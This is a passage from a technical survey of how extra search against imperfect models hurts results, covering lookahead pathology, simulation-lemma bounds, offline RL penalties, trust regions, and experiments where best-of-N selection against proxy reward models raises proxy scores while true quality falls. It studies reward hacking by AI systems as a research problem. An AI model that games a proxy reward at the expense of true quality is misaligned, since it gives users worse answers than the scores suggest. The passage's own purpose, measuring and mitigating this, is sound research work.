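The last row resembles the optimizer's curse, because a single overrated move can make a lost position look won. On the opponent's turn, if both moves lead to positions like those in the last row, the search goes wrong only when it misjudges both, so the error falls to 19% × 19%, or under 4%. If only one does and the other leads to a win for the program, the error stays above 17%. Two levels of search therefore reduce the original 10% error when neighbouring positions are alike and increase it when they are mixed.

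Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, summarize later work that found deeper search hurts most when each position offers many moves, neighbouring positions differ in value, and the evaluator uses only a few distinct scores. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, first presented in 1985, ran one program with two evaluators. Deeper search hurt when the evaluator recognized wins only at the very end of the game, but not when it recognized them at several depths.

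Real games are mostly, but not entirely, free of the problem. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found affected positions in two chess endgames, a modified version of the African game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one player. Zuckerman and colleagues put the share of affected positions at 5.5% to 9.2% for chess and 19.7% for the 8-puzzle. The effect can occur without an opponent, and *Thinking Too Much* describes it as a practical problem in pathfinding.

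Monte Carlo tree search, used in the Go program AlphaGo, averages the results below each move instead of taking the highest or lowest. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that it can also get worse with more search, even with a perfect evaluator. Their proof requires the search to explore extremely widely, so that good and bad moves end up with nearly the same average. In that case, the way the search combines scores causes the problem, so a more accurate evaluator wouldn't fix it.

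Zuckerman and colleagues propose a remedy that separates trust from effort. Their program can still search ten moves ahead, but it carries an estimate of the error up the tree along with each value and ignores the deeper scores wherever they would increase the error. It played better than ordinary minimax in a version of kalah where deeper search often made play worse.

### How much a small model error can cost

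In board games, the program at least has exact rules for what each move does. A planner with a learned model can be wrong about the effects of its actions as well. The *simulation lemma*, a basic result in reinforcement learning, bounds the gap between the reward that the model predicts for a *policy* (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) and the reward that the policy would really earn.

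Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 and the model knows the rewards exactly. Later rewards count for less, because each step multiplies them by a discount factor γ. The *effective horizon*, h = 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps matter, so γ = 0.9 gives h = 10. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next state, for any state and action. The older form of the lemma says that the gap is at most

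δh(h − 1).

It grows roughly with the square of the horizon because a longer task has more steps where the model can go wrong and more reward to lose after each one. However, this version counts a fresh mistake at every step, even when the model's prediction has already gone wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the predicted and real futures overlap. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − δ of the overlap, so at least (1 − δ)^t is left after t steps. This lowers the bound to

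δh(h − 1) / (1 + δ(h − 1)),

which nobody can improve, because they construct a case that reaches it exactly. With δ = 0.01, the two versions compare as follows.

| Effective horizon | Older bound | Tight bound | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 10 |
| 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | 1,000 |

A model that is 99% accurate at every step can therefore be off by half of the total reward over 100 steps. A planner that adopts the policy that scores highest under the model can fall short of the best policy by up to twice the bound, because the model may overestimate the chosen policy and underestimate the best one.

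### Exploitable models

Large errors in predicted value don't always lead to bad choices. A model that halves the value of every policy still ranks the best policy first. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines safety by rankings. It calls a world model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from their real values. For example, policy A might really earn 8 and policy B 6, while the model predicts 7 for A and 9 for B.

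The main theorem applies to any set that contains some policy together with all slight variations of it. On such a set, every model either ranks all the policies exactly as reality does or is exploitable. (The theorem leaves out cases where the model or reality values every policy equally.)

The proof uses small adjustments to a policy, such as turning left 31% of the time instead of 30%. At any policy, one direction raises the predicted value fastest, and one raises the real value fastest. If those directions differ at all, some adjustment raises the predicted value and lowers the real one, which gives a reversed pair. If the directions agree throughout the set, the model must rank every policy correctly. This is because, with finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials, so agreement in a small region extends everywhere.

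The problem remains even if the planner is limited to good policies, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies whose value is within a fixed distance of the best, however small that distance. But the theorem proves only that a reversed pair exists. The two policies may differ only slightly in value, and a reversal directly misleads a planner only if it involves the policy that the model ranks first.

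The theorem does not cover a planner that chooses from a short list of fixed policies. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that such lists can be safe from reward hacking, where the predictions are right but the reward function is wrong. For any finite list that meets a mild condition, there is an imperfect but still informative reward function that scores some unequal policies as equal but never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

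World models have no such guarantee, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows with a two-state example. In each state, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. The best policy always takes the rewarded action. The second-best takes the same action in both states, which earns the reward in only one of them, and the worst never takes the rewarded action. This order holds however the world moves between the states, so every possible model ranks the policies correctly and no imperfect ranking exists.

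The paper says that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets", but this example doesn't fully support that claim. It rules out a general guarantee but doesn't produce a reversal. It is still not known which finite lists allow an imperfect but safe model.

### The safe horizon

Since small reversals may not matter, the paper also defines a weaker condition. A model is ε-exploitable if it prefers one policy by more than ε while reality prefers the other by more than ε. For that to happen, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must exceed ε. The simulation lemma can rule this out if the horizon is short enough. Setting Lobel and Parr's tight bound equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon,

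H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

No reversal larger than ε is possible if the effective horizon is at most H.

Suppose the designer will tolerate reversals of up to ε = 1, the most that one step can earn, and the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability (δ = 0.01). Then the safe horizon is H = (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps, equivalent to a discount factor of about 0.91. A model four times as accurate, with δ = 0.0025, has a safe horizon of 21 steps. A safe horizon of 101 steps requires δ = 0.0001, a hundred times the accuracy needed for 11. A simpler rule, √(ε/δ), gives 10 steps in the first case and always gives a slightly shorter horizon than the full formula.

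The formula is exact for the worst case but may be very pessimistic for a particular model. In one of the paper's examples, with an effective horizon of 10, the theory allows a reversal of up to 8.8, but the largest that occurs is 0.66. In another, the figures are 8.5 and 4.35.

It is also hard to use in practice, because δ is the model's worst error over all states and actions. A model can do very well on its test data and still have δ near 1 because of one situation it wasn't trained on. With ε = 1, that reduces the safe horizon to two steps. δ also doesn't measure how far off a prediction is. If a model predicts one exact position for a robot arm and is always a millimetre off, it puts all its probability on the wrong state, so δ = 1 even though the model may be adequate for picking up a cup.

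A short planning horizon also doesn't make the *task* any shorter. If people care about the next 100 steps, a planner that considers only 11 may reliably choose the better policy over 11 steps and the worse one over 100. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analyse this trade-off. They separate the evaluation horizon, which belongs to the task, from the planning horizon, which the designer chooses. With rewards of at most 1, their bound on the planner's loss can be written as

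(h_task − h) + 2h²σ,

where h is the planning horizon and σ measures how unreliable the model is because of limited data. The first term is the cost of ignoring the later part of the task, and the second is the cost of trusting the model. If the task's horizon is 100 and σ = 0.01, the sum is smallest at h = 25. Four times as much data halves σ, and the best planning horizon doubles to 50. (This treats σ as independent of h, which is only approximately true, and the bound is too loose to predict actual losses.)

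A longer planning horizon also increases the number of policies that a planner might select because of errors in the model. At a horizon of one step, it can select only the policy with the best immediate rewards, but at long horizons it can select nearly any policy, depending on the model's predictions. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a flexible statistical model fits the noise in its data. In their tests on random tasks with ten states and two actions, planning over less than the full horizon often gave better results, and the best horizon grew with the amount of data.

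### Short rollouts, penalties and halting

Shortening the planning horizon reduces both computation and trust. Three methods from 2019 and 2020 let a designer limit trust without limiting the planner's computation.

Janner and colleagues introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO) in 2019. The agent collects states from the real world, and the model predicts a few steps onward from each one. The agent then uses these predicted sequences, called *rollouts*, to improve its policy. Starting from real states and keeping rollouts short limits how far errors can build up. If each predicted step is right 99% of the time, a five-step rollout is entirely right 95% of the time, but a 1,000-step rollout only about once in 23,000 tries. The agent can still learn long tasks because the real starting states are spread along the whole task. In MBPO, the rollout length sets how far the agent trusts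 the model, and the number of rollouts sets the search effort.

MBPO keeps collecting real experience, which can expose the model's mistakes. Yu and colleagues designed model-based offline policy optimization (MOPO), published in 2020, for cases where the agent has only a fixed set of past data. It searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted total of

r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where r̂ is the predicted reward for taking action a in state s, u is an estimate of how wrong the model may be there, and λ is the trust setting. The coefficient λ is an exchange rate, the amount of predicted reward that the planner will give up to avoid one unit of uncertainty. Suppose plan A has a predicted total reward of 10 and a total uncertainty of 2, while plan B has 8 and 0.5. The planner picks A if λ is below 1.33 and B if it is above. More search may turn up a better plan than either, but it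 doesn't change this comparison.

The theory also suggests a value for λ. If u is the share of probability that the model may have misplaced, a misplaced step can at most lose the agent all its future reward, which is worth up to γh, or h − 1, when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At an effective horizon of 10, λ should therefore be 9, and a step with 1% uncertainty has 0.09 subtracted from its predicted reward. The penalized prediction then never exceeds what the policy would actually earn. This holds only if u never understates the error, which designers can't guarantee. In practice, MOPO trains several models, estimates u from their predicted uncertainty, and treats λ as a number to tune.

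MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues also published in 2020, uses a cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. It trains several models and marks a state-action pair as unknown if the models' predictions disagree by more than a threshold. In the version of the world used for planning, any unknown pair leads to a halt state that has a very low reward and that the planner cannot leave. The planner therefore uses the model's predictions without a penalty for known pairs and avoids unknown ones. A higher threshold lets it use more of the model's predictions but also exposes it to more of the model's errors.

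MOPO and MOReL resemble pessimism in answer selection, but that pessimism limits how far the system moves from the base policy, while these methods use estimates of the model's uncertainty. They can allow an unusual plan if the models predict similar outcomes for it. But models trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction with high confidence, and neither method detects such an error, however strict its setting.

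Older algorithms such as R-Max do the reverse and treat unfamiliar states as more attractive. This makes sense for an agent that is still learning and can tolerate mistakes, because each visit provides data that corrects the model. An agent that must rely on a fixed dataset can't collect new data to correct its model.

### Trust regions

When a system can check its results, it can adjust its trust as it goes. Numerical optimization has done this for decades with *trust-region methods*. Suppose a program wants to minimize a cost that is expensive to calculate. It builds a simple model of the cost around the current point, along with a radius within which it believes the model. It finds the best step inside that radius according to the model, calculates the true cost there, and computes

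ρ = actual improvement / predicted improvement.

In the standard textbook version, by Nocedal and Wright, the program shrinks the radius to a quarter of the step's length if the ratio ρ is below 1/4. It doubles the radius if ρ is above 3/4 and the step reached the edge. Otherwise the radius stays the same. The program takes the step if ρ is above some small threshold, such as 0.1, and otherwise stays where it is.

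Suppose the true cost is x⁴ + x² − 4x, but the program's model includes only x² − 4x. The program is at x = 0 with a radius of 2. The model's best step is to x = 2, where it predicts a cost of −4, an improvement of 4. The true cost there is 12, so the actual improvement is −12 and ρ = −3. The program rejects the step and shrinks the radius to 0.5. It then tries x = 0.5, where the predicted improvement is 1.75 and the actual improvement is 1.69. This gives ρ = 0.96, so the program moves to x = 0.5 and doubles the radius to 1.

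Search effort and trust are fully separate here. The program can search for the model's best step for any length of time, but the step must stay within the radius, which grows only when the model's predictions have been accurate. This method doesn't require knowing the model's error in advance, whereas the safe horizon, MOPO's penalty and Huang and colleagues' β all do.

The method works because the program can measure the true objective after every step and reject a step that turns out badly. It can do neither in a one-shot decision, such as when a language model picks one answer from a thousand, because no measurement of the answer's true quality is available before the user reads it. People can compare predicted and actual quality on earlier prompts, but the ratio they get applies only to similar prompts and similar amounts of search.

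A robot that replans after each movement is in between. It can compare its arm's actual position with the position the model predicted, and plan fewer steps ahead if they differ. However, this comparison tests the model's predictions, not whether the task is going well, and the robot can't undo a movement that has already caused damage, such as knocking over a glass.

Feedback also has to be accurate relative to the predicted improvement. If the predicted improvement is 1.75 and the measurement of the true objective is typically off by 2, a single ratio provides almost no information about the model, so the system has to repeat the measurement before it changes the radius. Averaging 16 independent measurements at each of the two points reduces the typical error in the improvement to about 0.7, but requires 32 trials for one step.

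## Experiments: reranking answers with a reward model

To test whether true quality rises and then falls as N grows, researchers must judge thousands of answers at every setting, and paying people to do this is very expensive. In 2022 Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead of human graders. Later experiments have mostly copied that design or used questions with known answers.

### The rise and fall of true reward

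Gao and colleagues used a *gold* reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and treated its score as the true objective. They used it to compare about 100,000 pairs of answers from a GPT-3 model, and trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then ran best-of-N with each proxy as the evaluator and checked the gold scores of the answers it picked.

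The proxy's score kept rising with N, but the gold score rose and later fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the base policy. For best-of-N that divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so d is 1.2 at N = 10, 1.9 at N = 100 and 2.4 at N = 1,000. The gain in gold reward followed

gain = d(α − βd),

where α is how fast quality improves at first and β is how fast the proxy's errors catch up. They chose this formula from results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

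The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Because d grows slowly with N, how much gain is lost by choosing too large an N depends on where the peak is. If the peak is at N = 10, an N ten times larger keeps 63% of the best gain, and the gain reaches zero at about N = 740. If the peak is at N = 100, an N ten times larger keeps 92%, and the gain doesn't reach zero until N is about 5 million.

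Larger proxies and more training data both raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Changing the base policy had less effect on the peak. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same distance.

Gao and colleagues also trained the policy against the proxy with reinforcement learning, adding a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty is a trust setting, but it worked no better than stopping training early. At any distance from the original model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

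The gold-model design probably makes the evaluator's task too easy. The gold model's judgments are simpler than a person's and never contradict each other, and the model had the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies. A reward model trained on real human choices may have errors that this experiment can't reveal.

### More data and more evaluators

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeats the experiment with newer open models. A gold model with 70 billion parameters scores answers from Qwen3-4B, the proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and N goes up to 8,192. The paper finds that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data. If the relationship were exactly proportional, a team with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double the gain.

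The accompanying theory also ties search effort to the amount of data. It recommends a KL divergence that grows with log M. For best-of-N the divergence is roughly log N, so the right N grows as a power of M, somewhere between √M and M. Collecting more comparisons therefore allows a larger N, but more computing power alone does not justify raising N past this limit.

The evidence for the exact formula is weaker. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fits almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), and slightly better when noise flips a third of the labels. The paper also reports only the gain at the best N, which it identifies from gold scores, so it doesn't show how much these newer proxies lose past their peak.

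An early remedy for over-optimization was to train several reward models and combine their scores. Averaging five models cuts their independent errors by more than half. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested such ensembles with a gold reward model and found that they reduced over-optimization. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles did better when each member had its own pretraining run than when members shared pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds beat a single reward model, but neither eliminated reward hacking, because averaging can't cancel errors common to every member. Training several reward models is also expensive.

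### Separate trust settings in practice

Huang and colleagues tested their pessimistic method, which sets N and the trust parameter β separately, on questions with known answers. They used about 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, 512 harder problems from MATH, and about 200 college-level multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The base policies were small open language models, and the four reward models had about 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers generated about 20,000 answers and drew random subsets to simulate searches of different sizes.

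In the main comparison, best-of-N and pessimism both used N = 8,192, and pessimism used the best β for each case. The table shows the change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the base policy's accuracy, so a rise from 50% to 55% counts as +10%.

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini: best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini: pessimism | Mistral-7B: best-of-N | Mistral-7B: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% | −12.1% | +4.2% |
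| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM | +13.1% | +12.4% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

OASST is the weakest of the four reward models. With Phi-3-Mini as the base policy, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.61%, while pessimism raised it by 0.87% with a standard error of 0.94. Pessimism therefore prevented the harm but didn't clearly improve on the base policy. With stronger reward models, the two methods were usually close, which fits the theory's prediction for right-or-wrong tasks. Huang and colleagues expect a larger gap under finer grading, such as checking whether a proof is sound as well as whether its final answer is right.

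Best-of-N beat pessimism by ten points with Mistral-7B and ArmoRM. On one GSM8K question, with answers from a different base policy, Huang and colleagues found that ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct answer. In such a case, a large enough search always selects a correct answer, and pessimism can only hurt. However, pessimism chooses the same answers as best-of-N when β is small enough, so the gap suggests that every β they tried was too large for this reward model.

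The comparison also favours pessimism because it was the only method tuned to each case. Huang and colleagues say that the two methods perform similarly when N is also chosen well. Pessimism's main advantage in these tests was that a large N did little harm. As N grew, its accuracy declined less than that of best-of-N over a range of β, although avoiding the decline entirely usually took some tuning.

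When the system rejected every draw under pessimism, the experiments used the best-of-N answer, whereas the theory uses a fresh one from the base policy. This caused a small dip in accuracy at low values of β, where rejecting every draw is more likely.

Huang and colleagues also tested the methods on 128 open-ended requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but the results were too noisy to show which method did better. This gap in the evidence is significant because people rely on reward models most for requests that have no answer key.

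Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n, in which a higher λ means more trust in the evaluator. In a controlled test, they generated 60,000 answers to one prompt. They made the true reward match the proxy reward except among the answers with the highest proxy rewards, where the true reward fell as the proxy reward rose. Even when this mismatch affected only the top 5% of answers, the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onward. At n = 50, there is a 92% chance that at least one answer comes from that 5%, and best-of-n then always returns such an answer.

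Their more realistic test used a gold reward model and proxies with only 44 million parameters. They trained the proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where the true reward peaked and then fell, soft best-of-n with the best λ reached the peak without the later decline. If a proxy always disagreed with the gold model, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy.

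Khalaf and colleagues report that soft best-of-n reaches the peak, but they don't report that it exceeds it. Ordinary best-of-n also reaches the peak at the right n. So in both sets of experiments, a separate trust setting protected the system from searching too much but did little that a well-chosen n couldn't do. This makes sense because both methods use the same scores as best-of-n and only change how strongly the system responds to them.

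### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

The *caution* method in *From Curiosity to Caution* adds an estimate of how unfamiliar each answer is to the reward model.

1. Generate ordinary answers to a set of prompts with the base policy. Nobody has to grade them.
2. Run each answer through the reward model and record its internal activations at a chosen layer.
3. Train a second network, the predictor, to produce the same activations from the prompt and answer.
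4. When choosing among candidates, compute α, the predictor's squared error on each one. The error tends to be small for answers like those in the training data and large for unusual ones.
5. Return the candidate with the highest r − λα, where r is the reward model's score.

A larger λ means *less* trust in the reward model, as in the world-model penalties. The method turns the bonus that some reinforcement-learning agents receive for unfamiliar states into a penalty.

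The predictor shouldn't be too accurate. Versions with a fuller architecture matched the reward model's activations more closely but selected worse answers, with a final accuracy of about 78% to 80% instead of 81% to 82%. A very capable predictor has low error even on strange answers, so its error can no longer be used to identify them.

The main experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base policy and OASST as the reward model, with N from 1 to 512. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K questions, so MATH-500 tested it on harder mathematics and BIG-Bench Hard on a different kind of reasoning problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

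| Selection by | GSM8K: best N | GSM8K: N = 512 | MATH-500: best N | MATH-500: N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard: best N | BIG-Bench Hard: N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5%, while accuracy with the combined score fell from a peak of 82.6% to 81.1%. The penalty therefore raised peak accuracy as well as reducing the decline. On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model did so badly that the penalty alone reached 22.1% at N = 512, twice the accuracy of the combined score. Placing no trust in the reward model worked best on both BIG-Bench Hard and MATH-500.

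A sweep over λ on GSM8K shows that the reward model contributed little. Here λ is a mixing weight that runs from the reward model alone at 0 to the penalty alone at 1.

| λ | Accuracy at best N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| 0.4 | 80.3 | 76.0 |
| 0.6 | 81.5 | 80.2 |
| 0.8 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 79.8 |

At the best setting, 0.8, the penalty had four times the weight of the reward. Dropping the reward model lowered accuracy at N = 512 by only 1.2 points, while dropping the penalty lowered it by almost 10. Accuracy also depended on which network's activations the predictor learned to match. With a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

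In one pair of examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, although it lacked the final line that the instructions required. The penalty moved that answer down to 996th and raised a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. The penalty may therefore be working partly as a format checker. If so, an ordinary program that looks for the required line could remove many of the same answers with less computation.

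Favouring familiar answers works when the base policy's typical answers are better than the ones the reward model scores highest. It works poorly on a hard problem whose only correct solution looks unusual.

The paper also proves that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified case, where the reward model is right about some features of an answer and wrong about the rest. If its errors vary as much as true quality does, best-of-N achieves 71% of the possible improvement at every N, while caution approaches 100% as N grows. True quality never falls as N grows in this case, even under best-of-N, so the theorem supports the penalty but doesn't explain the decline in the experiments.

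### How common the decline is

OASST and the 44-million-parameter proxies are weak evaluators, so they may make over-optimization look more common than it is. To look for it more widely, Gui and colleagues first used Qwen2.5-7B to generate 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500, then scored the answers with four reward models. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none of the eight resulting curves showed a statistically clear decline.

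One of the reward models, Tulu-3 8B, failed on MATH-500 when Gui and colleagues showed it only the answers. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at N = 256. The change of format, and not only the missing question, may have caused some of this failure, because the clear decline disappeared when they masked the question but kept the usual conversation format.

Another analysis used a public collection from 2024 covering 13 reward models and five tasks, or 65 combinations. Wrong answers dominated the top scores in only six combinations, all on MBPP+, a Python programming benchmark. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 points at N = 32. With Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, accuracy was highest with a single random answer and 7.6 to 17.1 points lower with best-of-32. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters, so using a large reward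 model doesn't necessarily prevent this loss.

On those six combinations, capping N raised accuracy by 9.2 points over always using N = 32. A version of soft best-of-N that uses ranks instead of raw scores also gained 9.2 points. As in the earlier experiments, a good limit on search effort and a good trust setting worked about equally well.

The collection has only 32 answers per prompt, so it can't reveal failures that appear only in larger searches. It also provides little evidence about reward models released since 2024. The caution experiments include two small, newer models from the Skywork V2 series, and best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K still declined with either one. A Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-4B did better in Gui and colleagues' tests, where accuracy on MATH-500 was highest at N = 256, the largest search they tried.

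### Auditing a trust setting before use

The best settings in these experiments came from comparing results with known answers. Huang and colleagues picked the best β for each case, the λ sweep used GSM8K's correct answers, and Khalaf and colleagues used gold scores. A team that deploys a system doesn't have the correct answers to its users' questions, so it has to choose the setting on other questions and hope that the setting also works for its users' questions.

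In the caution experiments, an audit on GSM8K would have favoured combining the reward model with the penalty, but on BIG-Bench Hard that combination was 11 points worse at N = 512 than ignoring the reward model. A team therefore needs labelled examples from each kind of task the system will handle, and many of them. With about 200 MMLU questions, Huang and colleagues' standard errors for Phi-3-Mini were about 5% to 6%, as large as most of the differences between the two methods.

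Choosing the best of several settings and then reporting its accuracy on the same questions is also subject to the optimizer's curse, because the selection is now among settings instead of answers. Gui and colleagues avoid this by splitting their labelled data in two.

Looking up the reward model's accuracy on a public benchmark would be an easier audit, but that accuracy predicts downstream results poorly. Such benchmarks typically measure how often the model prefers the better of two answers. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al., 2025) found only a weak correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) showed that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training very slow if it gives typical answers nearly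 the same score. This matters less for best-of-N, which depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate ranking is ideal however close the scores are.

Gui and colleagues got more encouraging results when they compared ways to predict which reward models and tasks would benefit from a cap on N. A check of the top-scoring answers ranked the riskier case higher 98.3% of the time, and ordinary ranking accuracy did so 97.2% of the time, a difference too small to be statistically clear. The spread of the top scores, which needs no labels, did so only 35.5% of the time, worse than guessing. They measured accuracy on the same kind of answers that best-of-N would choose from, which may be why it worked better here than benchmark accuracy did for Wen and colleagues. If so, a team should measure accuracy on its own base policy's answers, in the same format the deployed reward model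 will receive.

When no answer key exists, the audit has to use a judge, often another language model whose scores vary from one run to the next. Using the same scores to select an answer and to evaluate it brings back the optimizer's curse. If a judge scores each of ten equally good answers four times, with a random error of standard deviation one per score, the highest of the ten averages overstates that answer's quality by 0.77 on average.

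Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, propose selecting an answer with three of the four scores and evaluating it with the fourth, then averaging the results over all four choices of held-out score. This gives an unbiased estimate for a system that selects with three scores. For a system that selects with all four, they prove that no calculation from those scores alone can give an unbiased estimate in general, but one fresh score for the winner is enough. Their experiments use only simulated scores. Fresh scores correct only for luck. If the judge consistently prefers long answers, every new score will have the same bias, and the team will need people or a reliable checker to detect it.

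## Experiments: step-by-step search guided by a verifier

Unlike reranking, which applies the evaluator once to finished answers, step-by-step search applies it while the base policy is still generating them. The evaluator's errors therefore also affect which answers the base policy finishes. Most of the experiments use mathematics problems, where a step is typically a line or short paragraph of the solution.

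### Beam search

In standard beam search, the verifier scores K candidates at each step, and the system keeps b of them. The base policy continues each of those b in K/b different ways, which makes K candidates again. The search ends with b complete solutions.

Both parameters set search effort. There is no separate setting for trust in the verifier, because the search uses only the order of the scores. A candidate gets a place in the beam over a rival whether it leads by 0.001 or 0.5.

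If a reranker underrates a correct answer, a better evaluator could still pick it out later, but beam search never completes a solution it has discarded. Suppose K is 64, b is 8, and the only sound approach to a geometry problem begins with an odd-looking construction that the verifier ranks ninth. Every later candidate continues one of the eight ranked above it, so even accurate later scores can't recover the construction. The earliest scores are probably also the least reliable, because the answer is still many steps away.

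Machine translation systems had a related problem when they ran beam search with the model's own probability as the score. In 2017 Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles reported that widening the beam past a certain point made translations worse. Two years later Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne found that the model rated an empty translation as the most probable one for more than half of their test sentences, and that narrow beams had worked well partly because they missed these empty translations.

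### When plain sampling catches up

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions without a verifier. They used two base policies with 7 billion parameters and two kinds of verifier. A *value model* estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer, while a *process reward model* estimates whether its steps are correct. They measured the share of problems for which the system finished at least one correct solution.

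With a single finished solution, search guided by a process reward model beat repeated sampling by more than 20 points on GSM8K. Repeated sampling was ahead at 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the value model at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The next table shows guided search's lead in percentage points, with DeepSeekMath as the base policy.

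| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

K was always 8b in this comparison, so guided search wrote about eight times as many steps, yet its relative performance still declined. Raising K with b fixed at 8 did not improve results and sometimes made them worse.

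The measure does favour variety, and 32 solutions from a beam may all share the same opening steps, unlike 32 independent samples. The measure suits tasks where a reliable checker can recognize the correct solution, such as formal proof. Without such a checker, a user who needs one answer may not benefit much from a larger share of problems having at least one correct solution among the candidates.

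To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches that used 64 candidates and kept 8. They leniently counted a partial solution as viable if any of 4 completions (16 on MATH) reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the base policy had generated viable candidates, but the value model had ranked all of them too low to keep.

They then tried drawing the 8 survivors at random, with probabilities that rise with the score. A temperature controls how steeply they rise, and so sets the level of trust in the verifier. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a temperature of 10 makes a candidate with the highest score about 11% more likely to be drawn than one with the lowest. This nearly random draw kept a viable candidate more often than the verifier's ranking did, by 6 points on MATH and 11 on unfamiliar Level 5 problems. The result applies to single selections, not whole searches,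 and a varied set of eight has an advantage when one viable member is enough.

### The luckiest error

Joo and Klabjan model these failures mathematically. They treat a partial solution's score as its true value plus a bias and a random error. The optimizer's curse then applies at every step, and when most candidates are dead ends, the largest upward error probably belongs to one of them.

Suppose 1 candidate in 16 is viable, and its true value exceeds the others' by two standard deviations of the verifier's error. If the system keeps only the top scorer, it keeps a dead end 41% of the time, or 62% of the time with 1 viable candidate in 64. A wider beam helps because the viable candidate is lost only if several dead ends outrank it. Keeping 4 of the 16 reduces the risk to 11%. The risk also accumulates over steps, as prediction errors do in planning.

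However, a larger search usually finds more viable candidates too. With 4 viable candidates in 64, the same rate as 1 in 16, the risk of keeping a dead end falls to 20%. Independent, normally distributed errors therefore don't explain why larger searches get worse, just as they don't in reranking. Errors shared by similar candidates are a more likely cause. If the verifier overrates one mistaken approach, a wide beam can fill up with versions of it.

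Joo and Klabjan's remedy, called maximin search, is aimed at shared errors. It keeps the set of partial solutions with the highest value of

total score − B × √(total similarity),

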